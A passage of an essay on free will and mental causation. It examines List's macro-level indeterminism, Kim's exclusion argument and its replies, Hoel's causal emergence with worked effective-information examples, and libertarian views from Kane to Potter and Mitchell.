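Each micro-state has exactly one successor, so the micro-level is deterministic. The macro-level supervenes on it but is still indeterministic, because macro-state A can lead to either B or C.

List defines this more generally. A history assigns a state to every moment, and the laws allow only some histories. A level is deterministic if any two allowed histories that match up to some moment also match afterwards. A function σ maps each micro-state to the macro-state it realises, so it also maps each micro-history to a macro-history. An action is possible for an agent at a given moment if she performs it in at least one allowed macro-history that matches the actual one up to that moment. In the model, both drink choices meet this condition.

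Coarse descriptions do not always produce branching. If a1 and a2 had both led to tea, coffee would not have been possible for her even at the macro-level. Colton may likewise have had only one option at that level, if every arrangement of particles that realises his hypnotised state leads to a tackle. This gives List's account an advantage over the conditional analysis, which implies that Colton was able to do otherwise.

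List also argues that his definition fits how people use the word "can". He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who proposed that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. We can travel from London to Paris by air, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of our bank balance. List thinks that when a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she means in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of every particle in his body and the whole history of the universe.

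### Is the openness only ignorance?

Coarse descriptions of dice and weather also leave more than one outcome open. "The die leaves the hand spinning" fits many exact micro-states, which lead to different numbers. A weather map that omits the position of each molecule also fits many micro-states, which lead to different weather. So if branching at the macro-level were enough for free will, dice and the weather would have it.

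List accepts the point about dice. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he agreed that coin tosses are indeterministic at the macro-level, but added that a system must also meet his other conditions to have free will. Elsewhere he distinguishes the indeterminism of random processes from that of available options. Our best theory of dice gives probabilities for the results, while our best theories of people describe options and the reasons for taking one of them. The toy model doesn't include this difference, so if the woman has options and the die does not, that is because of facts about her that the model leaves out.

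A more damaging objection is that the openness just reflects what the macro-level description leaves out. Gebharter (2020) develops this objection with a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*. Three micro-states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the last two realise the same macro-state but later lead to different macro-states. Given the shared macro-state, the probabilities of the two outcomes are 0.375 (0.3 divided by 0.8) and 0.625, so both seem possible.

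But the system is in just one micro-state. If we give that state a probability of 1 and the others 0, as Gebharter thinks determinism requires, only one branch remains. He concludes that the original probabilities could explain why an agent who doesn't know her micro-state feels free, but not how she could be free.

List's reply to such objections is that he has already granted micro-level determinism, the claim that the micro-state fixes everything. Macro-level indeterminism means that the macro-state does not fix what follows, and this remains true whatever anyone knows. He also denies that the finest level must be privileged. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless hierarchy of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism, with no bottom level to settle whether the system was "really" deterministic.

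This defends the consistency of List's definition, but van Inwagen's argument can be restated across levels. The microscopic past and the laws necessitate b. By supervenience, b necessitates that the woman reaches for tea. If nobody has a choice about the microscopic past and the laws, Finch and Warfield's rule implies that nobody has a choice about the tea. List would object to the step from physical necessity to what is possible for an agent. But the argument uses only supervenience, which he accepts, and a rule stated without reference to levels.

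The woman also has no say over whether she starts in a1 or a2. Sekatskaya and Gebharter report a similar objection from Alfred Mele. List holds that an agent can have several possible actions, only some of them rational for her, but Mele objects that the micro-state settles whether she takes a rational one, and she doesn't control the micro-state. Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, argue that placing freedom at a higher level fails to break the stalemate between compatibilists and incompatibilists. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* objects that List addresses a different problem from the traditional one.

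Sekatskaya and Gebharter think List should give up Fixity and accept that he is a compatibilist of a familiar kind. In the model, if the woman had reached for coffee, she would have started in a2, and her microscopic past would have been different all the way back. Lewis keeps the past almost intact and allows a violation of the actual laws, whereas List keeps the laws and the macroscopic past but allows a different microscopic one. That seems a fair description of what List's model provides, which is less than he promised incompatibilists.

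### Do explanations need real options?

List's other defence starts from the sciences of human behaviour. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by describing the options they had and why they took one of them. List points out that adding or removing an option can change what a theory predicts even when nobody takes that option. For example, an employee with a rival job offer may get a pay rise and stay. It's hard to explain the rise without mentioning the job she didn't take. List argues that if our best theories need to include options, and nothing else in science rules them out, we should accept that options are real, as we do with electrons.

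Gideon Rosen asks whether imagined options would do just as well as real ones. The employer might have raised her pay because he believed she could leave, whether or not she could. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the smaller set she considers, so they can't treat options merely as what she believes is possible. He adds that on Rosen's reading, people would be systematically mistaken whenever they deliberated, and that we have no reason to accept this if physical determinism leaves agents' options open.

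List is right that a shopper can overlook a jar of coffee on the shelf, so an option is more than something a person has in mind. But the theory may require only that she would have got the coffee if she had chosen it. We explain a chess program's move by listing the legal moves and their scores, and the explanation works even if we know the program is deterministic. The argument from science is therefore good support for the claim that choosing involves options, but much weaker support for the claim that the chooser could have taken a different one with everything else exactly the same.

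List says he would have to give up this defence of free will if psychology itself became deterministic, so that a person's psychological state and circumstances always fixed her action. He thinks this unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background usually explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour.

### What the sceptics leave standing

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky thinks the evidence counts against free will. In *Determined* (2023), he traces an action back through the brain activity of the preceding seconds, the hormones of the preceding hours, and then adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture. He finds no gap for free will at any stage. He challenges his opponents to show him a neuron, or a brain, whose activity is independent of this history. He also argues that chaos, emergence and quantum randomness do not give us free will, and that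 nobody deserves blame or praise.

Compatibilists reply that they never claimed any neuron fires independently of its past. List argues that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that shaped a person's character, and courts do not require such control. They ask whether the defendant planned the crime or was sleepwalking, and that difference is real even if both events had long causal histories. Sapolsky accepts that people form intentions and act on them, but he objects that asking only about the intention, and not about where it came from, is like judging a film by its last three minutes.

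His evidence shows that people have much less control over their characters than they tend to assume. It does not show that each action is determined, since most of the influences he describes only make actions more or less likely. It also does not show that the woman failed to choose tea. A complete history of why she dislikes lying awake would help explain her choice.

Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument is harder to answer by redefining freedom, because he starts by granting the compatibilist's conditions. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. In every version Plum acts on his own desires, approves of them and can respond to reasons.

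1. Neuroscientists created Plum and directly produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and his reasoning now leads inevitably to the murder.
3. His family and community trained him just as rigorously when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, because in each case factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either, at least in the sense of deserving blame simply for what he did.

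Some compatibilists reply that the first Plum is a poor example of an agent, since other people are doing his thinking for him. This is plausible for the first case but less so for the second, where nobody interferes after the programming. In 2008, Michael McKenna replied by taking the cases in reverse order. He argued that we have no clear reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, so if the cases are alike, we should be less sure that the manipulated Plum isn't. McKenna's reply shows that Pereboom has not proved his conclusion, but a compatibilist who accepts it has to leave open that a man whose thoughts other people produce could deserve blame for them.

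The cases also differ in whether Plum chooses. In the first, it is doubtful whether he decides or the neuroscientists decide for him. In the other three, he compares what he would gain by killing White with what he would gain by not doing so, and acts on the result. Pereboom does not deny that people deliberate and choose in this way. In a 2008 paper, he argued that someone who believes in determinism can deliberate rationally, provided she does not yet know what she will do and believes her deliberation will help bring it about. The woman by the kettle can therefore believe that the past has already fixed which drink she will have, and still need to think about how badly she slept in order to choose.

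## Does a choice cause anything that its physical basis does not?

The woman by the kettle thinks about her bad night because she expects her thinking to affect what she drinks. But if the firing of her neurons is enough to move her arm, it is hard to see what her decision adds.

Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the exclusion argument, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He aimed it mainly at fellow materialists who think a choice depends wholly on the brain but is not identical to any kind of brain state.

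### The exclusion argument

Let M be the woman's decision to have tea, N the brain state that realises it this morning, and B her arm rising towards the teapot.

1. Closure: if B has a sufficient cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose that this cause is N.
2. Distinctness: M is not identical to N or to any other physical state.
3. Exclusion: if N is a sufficient cause of B, nothing distinct from N also causes B, unless the two causes overdetermine it.
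4. No systematic overdetermination: two causes overdetermine an effect when each would have been enough without the other, as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment. This happens occasionally, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it happened whenever anyone did anything on purpose.
5. Therefore, M does not cause B.

Kim argues that her next thought, that she will need milk, also depends on a brain state. M could cause the thought only by causing that brain state, and N is already sufficient for that state.

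Random events in the brain would not help much either. If B has no sufficient cause, closure does not apply to it. But if N already fixes B's probability, M still has nothing to change.

The argument does not assume that minds are non-physical. If deciding is only a weakly emergent property of her neurons, M supervenes on the brain and is distinct from N, so the argument still applies. A strong emergentist can escape the argument by denying closure, but physiology provides good evidence for closure. A materialist who accepts closure has to deny that M is distinct from N or find a fault in the exclusion premise.

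Many philosophers suspect the argument is faulty because it seems to apply equally to interest rates, hearts and kettles, which also depend on finer-grained physical states. In 2003 Ned Block asked whether their causal powers would all drain away to the lowest level of physics, and what would happen if there were no lowest level. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. For example, a two-kilogram brick can break a window that none of its molecules could. He therefore restricted the argument to pairs of properties that belong to the same thing, such as deciding on tea and being in state N.

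Khan (2023) argues in *Epiphenomenalism from the Causal Exclusion Problem* that only properties at the fundamental level of physics have causal powers, and that the felt qualities of experience are real but cause nothing.

### Identifying the choice with the brain state

The simplest reply is to deny that M and N are distinct. If M is N, there is only one cause, and asking which of them moved her arm is like asking whether water or H2O put out a fire.

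But many different brain states could realise the same choice. The woman's neurons surely did not fire in exactly the same pattern the last time she chose tea, and her brother's brain has different neurons altogether. If choosing tea were identical to N, she could not have chosen tea last time, and her brother could never choose it. List makes a similar point about two taxi drivers. He asks one for Victoria Station and the other for King's Cross, and each takes him where he asked to go. It would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but it is easy once we know that each driver understood the request and intended to carry it out.

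Kim responded by making the identities more local. Choosing tea might be one kind of physical state in this woman, another in her brother and a third in some other species. Each choice then keeps its effects, but "choosing tea" no longer names a single property that all these choosers share.

Donald Davidson proposed in 1970 that each particular mental event is a physical event, even if no kind of mental event matches a kind of physical event. On his view, M causes B, but this leaves open which of M's properties make it cause B. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass because of its pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the words makes no difference. M might likewise move the arm because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it was a decision to have tea might make no difference.

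### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

Stephen Yablo's reply in *Mental Causation* (1992) concerns how specific a cause should be. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks.

The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, so by the reasoning of the exclusion argument, its being red was not a cause. That seems wrong, since the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at a crimson triangle. Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce the effect but as little unnecessary detail as possible. By this standard, "red" is about right for the pigeon's peck, while "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores blue.

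Red and scarlet also do not compete as causes the way two assassins do, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Yablo thought that brain states relate to mental states in much the same way. The brain state N is one way of deciding on tea, and the decision is more nearly proportional to the arm's rising than N is.

The comparison is inexact because scarlet and crimson things differ in colour, whereas two brain states could realise the same decision without differing at all as decisions. This difference need not defeat Yablo's reply, which depends only on the claim that M is not a separate event working alongside N. The exclusion premise is plausible for independent causes such as the assassins, but much less so for a property and a particular way of having it.

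Treating proportionality as a strict requirement on causes creates another problem. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin. "Red or tickled" then fits the pecking better than "red" does, but nobody would deny that the triangle's redness was the cause. Proportionality looks more like a guide to which cause is worth mentioning. If so, N is still a cause of the arm's rising, and Yablo has shown that the decision is usually the better cause to cite.

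### Changing the decision to see what happens

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward bases his account of causation on how scientists test for causes. He holds roughly that X causes Y if we could change Y by intervening on X, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of storms.

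By this test, the woman's decision is a cause. If her friend told her that the tea was stale, her decision would change and she would reach for the coffee instead.

A supporter of exclusion will object that the friend's remark changed her brain state too, so to test whether the decision itself has any effect, we should change it while holding the brain state fixed. We can do the equivalent with a barometer by moving the needle while the air pressure stays the same. But the decision supervenes on the brain, so it cannot change while the whole brain state stays the same. Woodward concludes that the demand makes no sense here. Our inability to meet it is therefore no evidence that the decision has no effect.

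Michael Baumgartner replied that Woodward's original definition did seem to require such a test, because anything that changes the decision also changes its physical basis, which could affect the arm by a separate route. Woodward amended the definition so that we need not hold a variable's supervenience base fixed. The amendment is reasonable if the decision and its physical basis are not rival causes, but that is part of what the two sides dispute.

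Holly Andersen (2009), in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency*, argues that any attempt to replace "decision" with a better variable from neuroscience faces a dilemma. If the neural variable picks out exactly the same cases as "deciding on tea", we must have used our knowledge of which brain states are decisions for tea to define it, so it has not replaced anything. If it picks out a somewhat different set of cases, someone has to show that this new grouping explains behaviour better. It may do so in particular cases, but there is no general reason to expect it.

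### What would have happened without this brain state?

In *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), List and Peter Menzies state the idea of a difference-making cause more exactly. One condition makes the difference to an effect if both of these claims are true:

- If the condition were present, the effect would be present.
- If the condition were absent, the effect would be absent.

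We evaluate such claims by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose that either of two patterns of neural firing, N1 or N2, could realise the intention M to reach for the teapot, and that N1 occurred this morning. If a few neurons had fired a little differently, N2 would have occurred instead, and her arm would still have risen. A larger change would have produced N3, which realises an intention to reach for the coffee.

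| Situation | Neural state | Intention M | Arm rises towards the teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | N1 | Present | Yes |
| The most similar situation without N1 | N2 | Present | Yes |
| The most similar situation without M | N3 | Absent | No |

The intention M meets both conditions. With the intention, the arm rises whether N1 or N2 realises it, and without the intention the arm goes elsewhere. N1 fails the second condition, because the arm would have risen without it. So the intention, rather than the particular neural state, makes the difference here. List and Menzies call the effect realisation-insensitive because it doesn't depend on how the brain realises the intention.

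This reverses Kim's conclusion only in some cases. If N2 had not been a nearby possibility, then without N1 she would have been in N3. N1 and M would then both have made the difference, and neither would have excluded the other. Whether the exclusion premise holds for difference-making causes is therefore an empirical question about particular systems.

The answer also depends on how we describe the effect. If N2 would have moved her arm slightly more slowly, N1 makes a difference to the arm's exact speed, but not to whether she reaches for the tea. Andersen argues similarly that a microphysical explanation often changes what we set out to explain. Someone who asks why the woman took tea does not usually want to know why her hand followed one path rather than another a millimetre to the left.

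There is some evidence that brains work this way. In 2004 Sam Musallam and colleagues recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys planning to reach for a target, and used a computer to identify each monkey's intended target from the firing. Discussing the experiment in a 2008 paper, Woodward argues that the exact pattern on one occasion is too specific to be what the reach depends on, because neurons do not fire identically each time a monkey plans the same reach.

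A critic could propose a less specific physical cause, "N1 or N2", which is present exactly when M is. It passes the same test as M, so List and Menzies have not ruled out a physical condition that makes the difference. But nothing obvious at the neural level explains why the list includes N1 and N2 but not N3. N1 and N2 both realise an intention to reach for the teapot, and grouping them on that basis returns us to Andersen's dilemma.

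### Making a difference and doing the work

Kim thought that causing something means producing it through a continuous process from cause to effect. Making a difference is a weaker relation. If a neighbour promises to water some plants and forgets, her forgetting makes the difference to whether they die, but no force or energy passes from her forgetting to the roots. Perhaps the movement of the woman's arm depends on her decision in the same way, while the neurons alone produce it.

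This objection faces a problem because many ordinary causes are not productive in Kim's sense. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that pulling a trigger removes the catch holding back a spring and does not push the bullet along the barrel. Muscles work similarly. The filaments in a resting muscle are ready to pull on each other, but another protein blocks them until a nerve signal releases calcium, which moves that protein aside. If only production counts as causation, the firing of the woman's motor neurons did not cause her arm to move either.

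A defender of production can look for it in the forces between particles. But at that level, neither neurons nor decisions are causes. This doesn't refute Kim's view of causation, but it means the view would exclude most of the causes that biologists discuss, along with decisions.

List also argues that the human and social sciences generally understand causes as difference-makers. Medicine seems to do the same. A clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery before anyone knows what its molecules do, because it compares how patients fare with and without the drug. Someone who wonders whether her decisions matter usually wants to know whether she would have acted differently if she had decided differently. That is a question about difference-making, which a description of how particles pushed one another would not answer.

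### Can a coarser description contain more causation?

List and Menzies's test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much causation there is at each level of description. In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that causal relationships can be stronger at a macro level of description than at the micro level beneath it. They called this causal emergence.

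Their measure is effective information. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) explains it as the information that interventions on a system carry about their effects. We put the system into each of its states equally often and measure how much we learn about its next state from knowing its starting state. Effective information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

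Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, illustrate the idea with a system that has four states, which we can call A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves at random to one of those three states, each with a probability of 1/3. If it is in D, it stays there. They give this formula:

EI = (1/n) Σ T(i,j) log₂[n T(i,j) / S(j)]

Here n is the number of states, T(i,j) is the probability of going from state i to state j, and S(j) is the sum of the probabilities of reaching j from each state. The sum runs over every pair of states, leaving out transitions with zero probability. In this example S(j) is always 1, so the calculation is short:

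- Starting in D contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because it narrows four possible next states to one.
- Starting in A contributes log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits, because it only narrows four possible next states to three. B and C contribute the same.
- The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, about 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into a single macro-state, G, leaves two states, G and D. The system always stays in the one it starts in. Each starting state narrows two possibilities to one, so the average is 1 bit. The grouped description has more effective information even though it has fewer states.

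This can happen because effective information is the product of two quantities. The size of the description, log₂ n, falls from 2 to 1. Effectiveness, Hoel's term for how reliably different causes lead to different effects, rises from about 0.41 to 1, which more than makes up for the loss of detail.

Grouping units doesn't always increase effective information. Yuan and colleagues describe a network of four on-off units with 1.15 bits of effective information. They group the units into two pairs and use a rule to decide which states of a pair count as "on". One rule raises effective information to 1.55 bits, while another rule for the same pairs lowers it to 0.18 bits.

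Causal emergence does not require randomness either. Hoel gives the example of six logic gates whose next state is always determined. Many of their states lead to the same next state, so it is often impossible to tell from a state which one came before it. The detailed description carries 2.43 bits, and the best grouped description carries 3.

The woman's decision is similar, in that many neural states could have led to the same reach for the teapot, and none of them was necessary for it. If the macro-state "intends to have tea" leads to its own distinctive effect more reliably than the neural states lead to theirs, Hoel's measure would be higher for the description in terms of intentions. Researchers have estimated causal emergence from brain-imaging data, but nobody has the full set of transition probabilities for a human brain, so this account of decisions is a conjecture.

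### Is the extra causation only in the description?

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), Joe Dewhurst objects that intervening on a system at the macro-level always means intervening at the micro-level too. We cannot put the system into macro-state G without putting it into one of the micro-states A, B or C. If G had more causal power than they do, something about them should have changed, but we have only changed how we describe them.

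The four-state example supports him. In the grouped calculation, the system started in G half the time and in D half the time. We can make the same interventions at the micro-level by starting in D half the time and in A, B and C one-sixth of the time each. Starting in D then doubles the probability that D comes next, from 1/2 to 1. Starting in A, B or C doubles the probability of each state that can follow, from 1/6 to 1/3. Each doubling is 1 bit of information, so the detailed description carries 1 bit, the same as the grouped one. The whole 0.19-bit gain came from starting in D more often. More generally, grouping states can never increase the information if the interventions are the same at both levels.

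Hoel treats the states at each level equally for the same reason that we test a light switch by trying it on and off, without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that would realise it. This is sensible experimental practice, but it makes the size of the gain depend on how we choose to test the system.

Dewhurst still finds Hoel's work interesting. He compares causally emergent descriptions to what Daniel Dennett calls real patterns, regularities that a higher-level description can capture more efficiently than a complete list of details. These patterns are not just inventions, because some descriptions are objectively more efficient than others. But someone who could keep track of every detail could in principle make the same predictions from the micro-level. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning it concerns explanation and prediction rather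 than new causal powers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar complaint in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, saying he could find little in one of Hoel's essays that even the most orthodox reductionist would reject.

### Sharing causation between levels

Hoel (2025) revises the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* and no longer uses effective information to detect emergence. He starts from two simpler notions, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect is probable when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect is improbable without the cause. He generalises these to a whole system as determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity, which is high when different states have different successors. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a score between 0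 and 1.

The old theory selected the single level with the most effective information and could exclude even the micro-level. The new theory follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and assigns each level the amount it adds to the score. The results below are for the four-state system, with A and B grouped first and C added afterwards.

| Description | Effective information (bits) | Score | Added at this level |
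|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A or B, C, D | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A or B or C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

This is a more moderate answer to Kim. Hoel no longer has to say that the macro-level overrides the micro-level, since both contribute. In a brain, individual neurons, groups of neurons and whole regions might each add something.

Hoel also claims that the new measure detects emergence under many different choices of intervention, and it does so in the example. With the matched interventions, the detailed description scores 0.5 and the grouped one still scores 1, although both carry 1 bit. The detailed description scores lower because its four states could carry up to 2 bits, while the grouped one could carry at most 1. The revision avoids one objection to the old theory, but the remaining gain is in efficiency, as we would expect from Dewhurst's interpretation.

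There is also no causal emergence if every micro-state has exactly one successor and no two share the same one, as would be the case in a closed universe with deterministic and reversible laws. Hoel answers that causation disappears from a model of the entire universe, because nothing outside it could intervene. The models scientists use cover only part of the world and contain uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the theory as a scientific tool. It also means that how much causal emergence a brain has can depend on how much of its surroundings we include in the system.

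Dewhurst notes that List and Marcus Pivato argue for nearly the opposite kind of emergence, in which a deterministic micro-level gives rise to an indeterministic macro-level. Someone could accept both kinds of emergence for different stages of a choice. Before the woman settles on tea, her macro-state might leave both drinks open, as List's account of freedom requires. Once she has formed the intention, it needs to reliably make her reach for the teapot, or it would give her little control over what she does.

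### How much of "my decision made me do it" survives?

| View | Did her decision make her take tea? | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, with the decision distinct from any brain state | No, the brain state did | Why the same reasoning would not take away the powers of hearts and neurons |
| Identity | Yes, because her decision was the brain state | Whether it worked by being a decision, and what different choosers have in common |
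| Proportionality | Yes, and this is a better answer than naming the exact brain state | Whether the exact brain state was a cause as well |
| Interventions and difference-making | Yes, because she would have acted differently had she decided differently | Whether causing requires production |
| Causal emergence | Yes, if the intention is part of a more reliable causal description | Whether that description identifies any additional power |

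The case for the ordinary claim that the woman's choice caused her to drink tea is strong. If her friend had mentioned in time that the tea was stale, she would have decided on coffee and taken it, while many small changes to her neurons would have left her drinking tea. Her deliberation is worthwhile because what she drinks depends on what she decides.

On all of these replies, the decision has no effect that its physical basis would not have produced. If every particle in her brain and surroundings were in the same state and obeyed the same laws, the decision could not have made her arm move differently. Anyone who thinks that choosing requires the power to produce such an additional effect has to reject causal closure.

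## Does choosing need indeterminism, a soul or a power of the whole agent?

Some philosophers are willing to reject closure. Others hope they won't have to, because physics itself may leave open what a person does next. Robert Kane's theory adds the least to the physical world, requiring only some indeterminism in the right part of the brain.

### A decision that could go either way

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to a meeting when she sees a man attacking someone in an alley. She thinks she should stop and get help, but her career depends on the meeting. Kane suggests that she makes two efforts at once, one to do what is right and one to overcome her scruples. Each effort is a process in her brain. The conflict between them makes her brain unusually sensitive to microscopic indeterminacy, so neither the past nor the laws of nature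 settle which effort will succeed.

Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table top to break it. Chance events in his arm might leave it undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does break, he can't blame chance, because he was trying to break it.

Kane calls such decisions self-forming actions because they shape the character that people later act from, and there may not be many of them. An honest official may be incapable of taking a bribe, but Kane would still say she refused it freely if earlier undetermined decisions helped make her honest. He needs indeterminism to explain how people can be ultimately responsible for what they do, but not to explain how the woman in the kitchen chose tea, presumably without any inner struggle.

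### Settling what was unsettled

Helen Steward thinks that action itself needs indeterminism. Her argument in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) applies to animals as well as people, and goes roughly like this:

1. When an animal acts, it settles at that moment how part of its body will move.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws settled every movement before there were any animals.
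4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever acts.

Steward is sure that dogs and people act, so she concludes that determinism is false.

A deterministic agent can settle what it will do in the sense that its action depends on its comparing its options, just as a spreadsheet total depends on the addition even though the figures and the formula fix the result. Steward's sense of "settle" also requires that the matter was really open until the agent acted. If choosing is settling in her sense, it needs indeterminism. But a compatibilist can accept everything we observe about dogs and people and still deny that they settle anything in that sense.

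### A new power or a soul

Timothy O'Connor thinks choosing requires more than an open future. In *Persons and Causes* (2000), he argues that the woman herself causes her intention to have tea. Her wish for something mild makes that intention more likely but does not produce it. Her power to cause intentions arises when matter is organised in the right way, and the laws governing the particles do not fix how she uses it. On this view, the power is strongly emergent because it depends causally on the brain's microscopic structure but is also, in O'Connor's words, "ontologically primitive" (quoted in Potter and Mitchell's *Naturalising Agent Causation*, 2022).

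C. D. Broad had already objected that the woman exists all morning, so naming her as the cause does not explain why the intention formed at 8.03 and not at 8.05. Defenders can answer that she had the relevant reasons and opportunity only at certain times, but this answer brings events back into the explanation. *The libertarian predicament* objects instead that the main theories treat agent causation as an extra factor that makes an intentional action free. If the action is complete without that factor, these theories have not shown that acting requires indeterminism.

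Richard Swinburne, in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013), defends a more traditional dualism. He holds that the essential part of a person is an immaterial soul. In his view, brain events cause experiences and desires, and the person's intentions cause brain events. Critics have asked since the seventeenth century how something immaterial could move matter. A dualist can reply that every causal explanation ends somewhere, and that we have no deeper account of why the basic physical forces act as they do.

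Jaegwon Kim's version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If two people fire guns at the same moment, we can match each gun to its victim by tracing the bullets. If two souls intend to raise an arm at the same moment, they have no positions or paths to explain why each moves its own body. Swinburne can call the pairing of a soul with its brain a basic fact, but this leaves a striking regularity unexplained.

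Adding a soul also doesn't explain how choosing works. A soul that chose tea for a reason would still have to represent the drinks and compare them. We could then ask whether its earlier states determined its choice.

### Organisms that exploit noise

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist, want the whole organism to be a cause without adding a soul or a new force. Mitchell gives the popular version of the view in *Free Agents* (2023). In their joint paper, they give eight conditions for agent causation, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

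- It stays out of thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings.
- It persists through time.
- It generates activity of its own.
- It works as an integrated whole.
- Its low-level physics leaves its next state open.
- Many low-level states can realise each of its higher-level states.
- Its history has shaped its structure.
- Things can be good or bad for it as a whole.

A neuron shows how some of these conditions fit together. Signals from other neurons let sodium ions into it, and it fires if enough charge builds up within a short time. Otherwise the charge drains away. Many patterns of input can make it fire, and their exact timing often makes no difference. Evolution and learning have adjusted neurons' thresholds and connections so that they respond to patterns that matter to the animal.

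Potter and Mitchell make the same point about a bacterium that swims towards food. A chemical triggers the movement, but the bacterium responds as it does because its ancestors survived by doing so. Potter and Mitchell argue that the chemical therefore means something good to the bacterium, and that a complete explanation of its behaviour must include this history. Neither the bacterium nor a brain simply waits for a stimulus. Potter and Mitchell report that performing a task typically changes activity in the relevant brain areas by only 1 or 2 per cent of the background level.

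Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised, thinks the present state of a brain never fixes its future exactly. He rejects the idea of a deterministic brain that gets an occasional jolt of random noise. In his view, the present state tightly constrains the next moment and constrains later ones progressively less. This leaves what he calls "causal slack", which allows the organism's organisation to make some outcomes much more likely than others. He compares this to a computer, whose circuits and software constrain the flow of electrons without breaking any physical law.

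The comparison suggests weak emergence. A computer's circuits consist of atoms, so a complete physical description of the computer already includes them. The same is true of a brain. Suppose the complete physical state of the woman and her surroundings gives tea a probability of 0.9 and coffee 0.1. That state includes the way her brain is organised, so the 0.9 already takes it into account. If her brain's organisation raised the probability of tea again, to 0.99, that would be strong emergence, because over many physically identical cases she would choose coffee a tenth as often as physics predicts. Potter denies that organisation changes the laws, so he seems committed to 0.9.

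Her history explains why her brain is organised as it is, but it affects her now only through her present state and surroundings. An exact physical duplicate of her that came into existence by accident this morning would be just as likely to reach for the tea.

Indeterminacy is therefore less useful against Kim's exclusion argument than Potter and Mitchell suppose. They take the argument to assume determinism, but it works just as well if physical causes fix only the probabilities of events. Their better reply, that behaviour depends on higher-level patterns, is close to List and Menzies's and would work just as well in a deterministic world.

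### What if the choice were replayed?

An undetermined decision may seem to be a matter of luck. Peter van Inwagen gives a version of this objection in *Free Will Remains a Mystery*. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state just before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times. If her decision is undetermined, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, say about half the time. Before the next replay, it would be natural to say that what she does is a matter of chance. Nothing about her differs between the replays until she decides, so nothing about her seems to explain why she lies in one and not in another.

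Kane replies that Alice never had the power to guarantee the result in advance, and that libertarians knowingly give up this kind of control. In each replay, she still does something she was trying to do. This explains why either decision would be her own, but not why she made one rather than the other. O'Connor can say that Alice herself caused the decision each time. Van Inwagen thinks this doesn't help, because the series of replays would look exactly the same.

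Steward tries to reduce the amount of luck. She argues that a man with every reason to move in with his girlfriend, and none against, does not need a real chance of deciding to refuse. He only needs to have been able to hold off from deciding at that moment. This is plausible for easy decisions, but Alice's decision is harder because she has reasons on both sides.

Potter answers a different version of the objection, in which a random event in the brain makes someone act. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart worried that a quantum trigger might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Potter replies that the openness of a decision does not come from any single event. Organisms have evolved to manage noise, and they can usually control what happens at the level of detail that matters to them. He grants that some versions of the luck objection reveal limits to this control. Those limits matter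 most in decisions like Alice's, where noise would affect whether she lies, not just how she phrases her answer.

In every replay, Alice considers lying and telling the truth and settles on one. The luck objection therefore gives us no reason to deny that she chooses. But the objection does make it hard to see how indeterminism gives her more control than she would have if her reasons determined her action.

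### Uncertainty without probabilities

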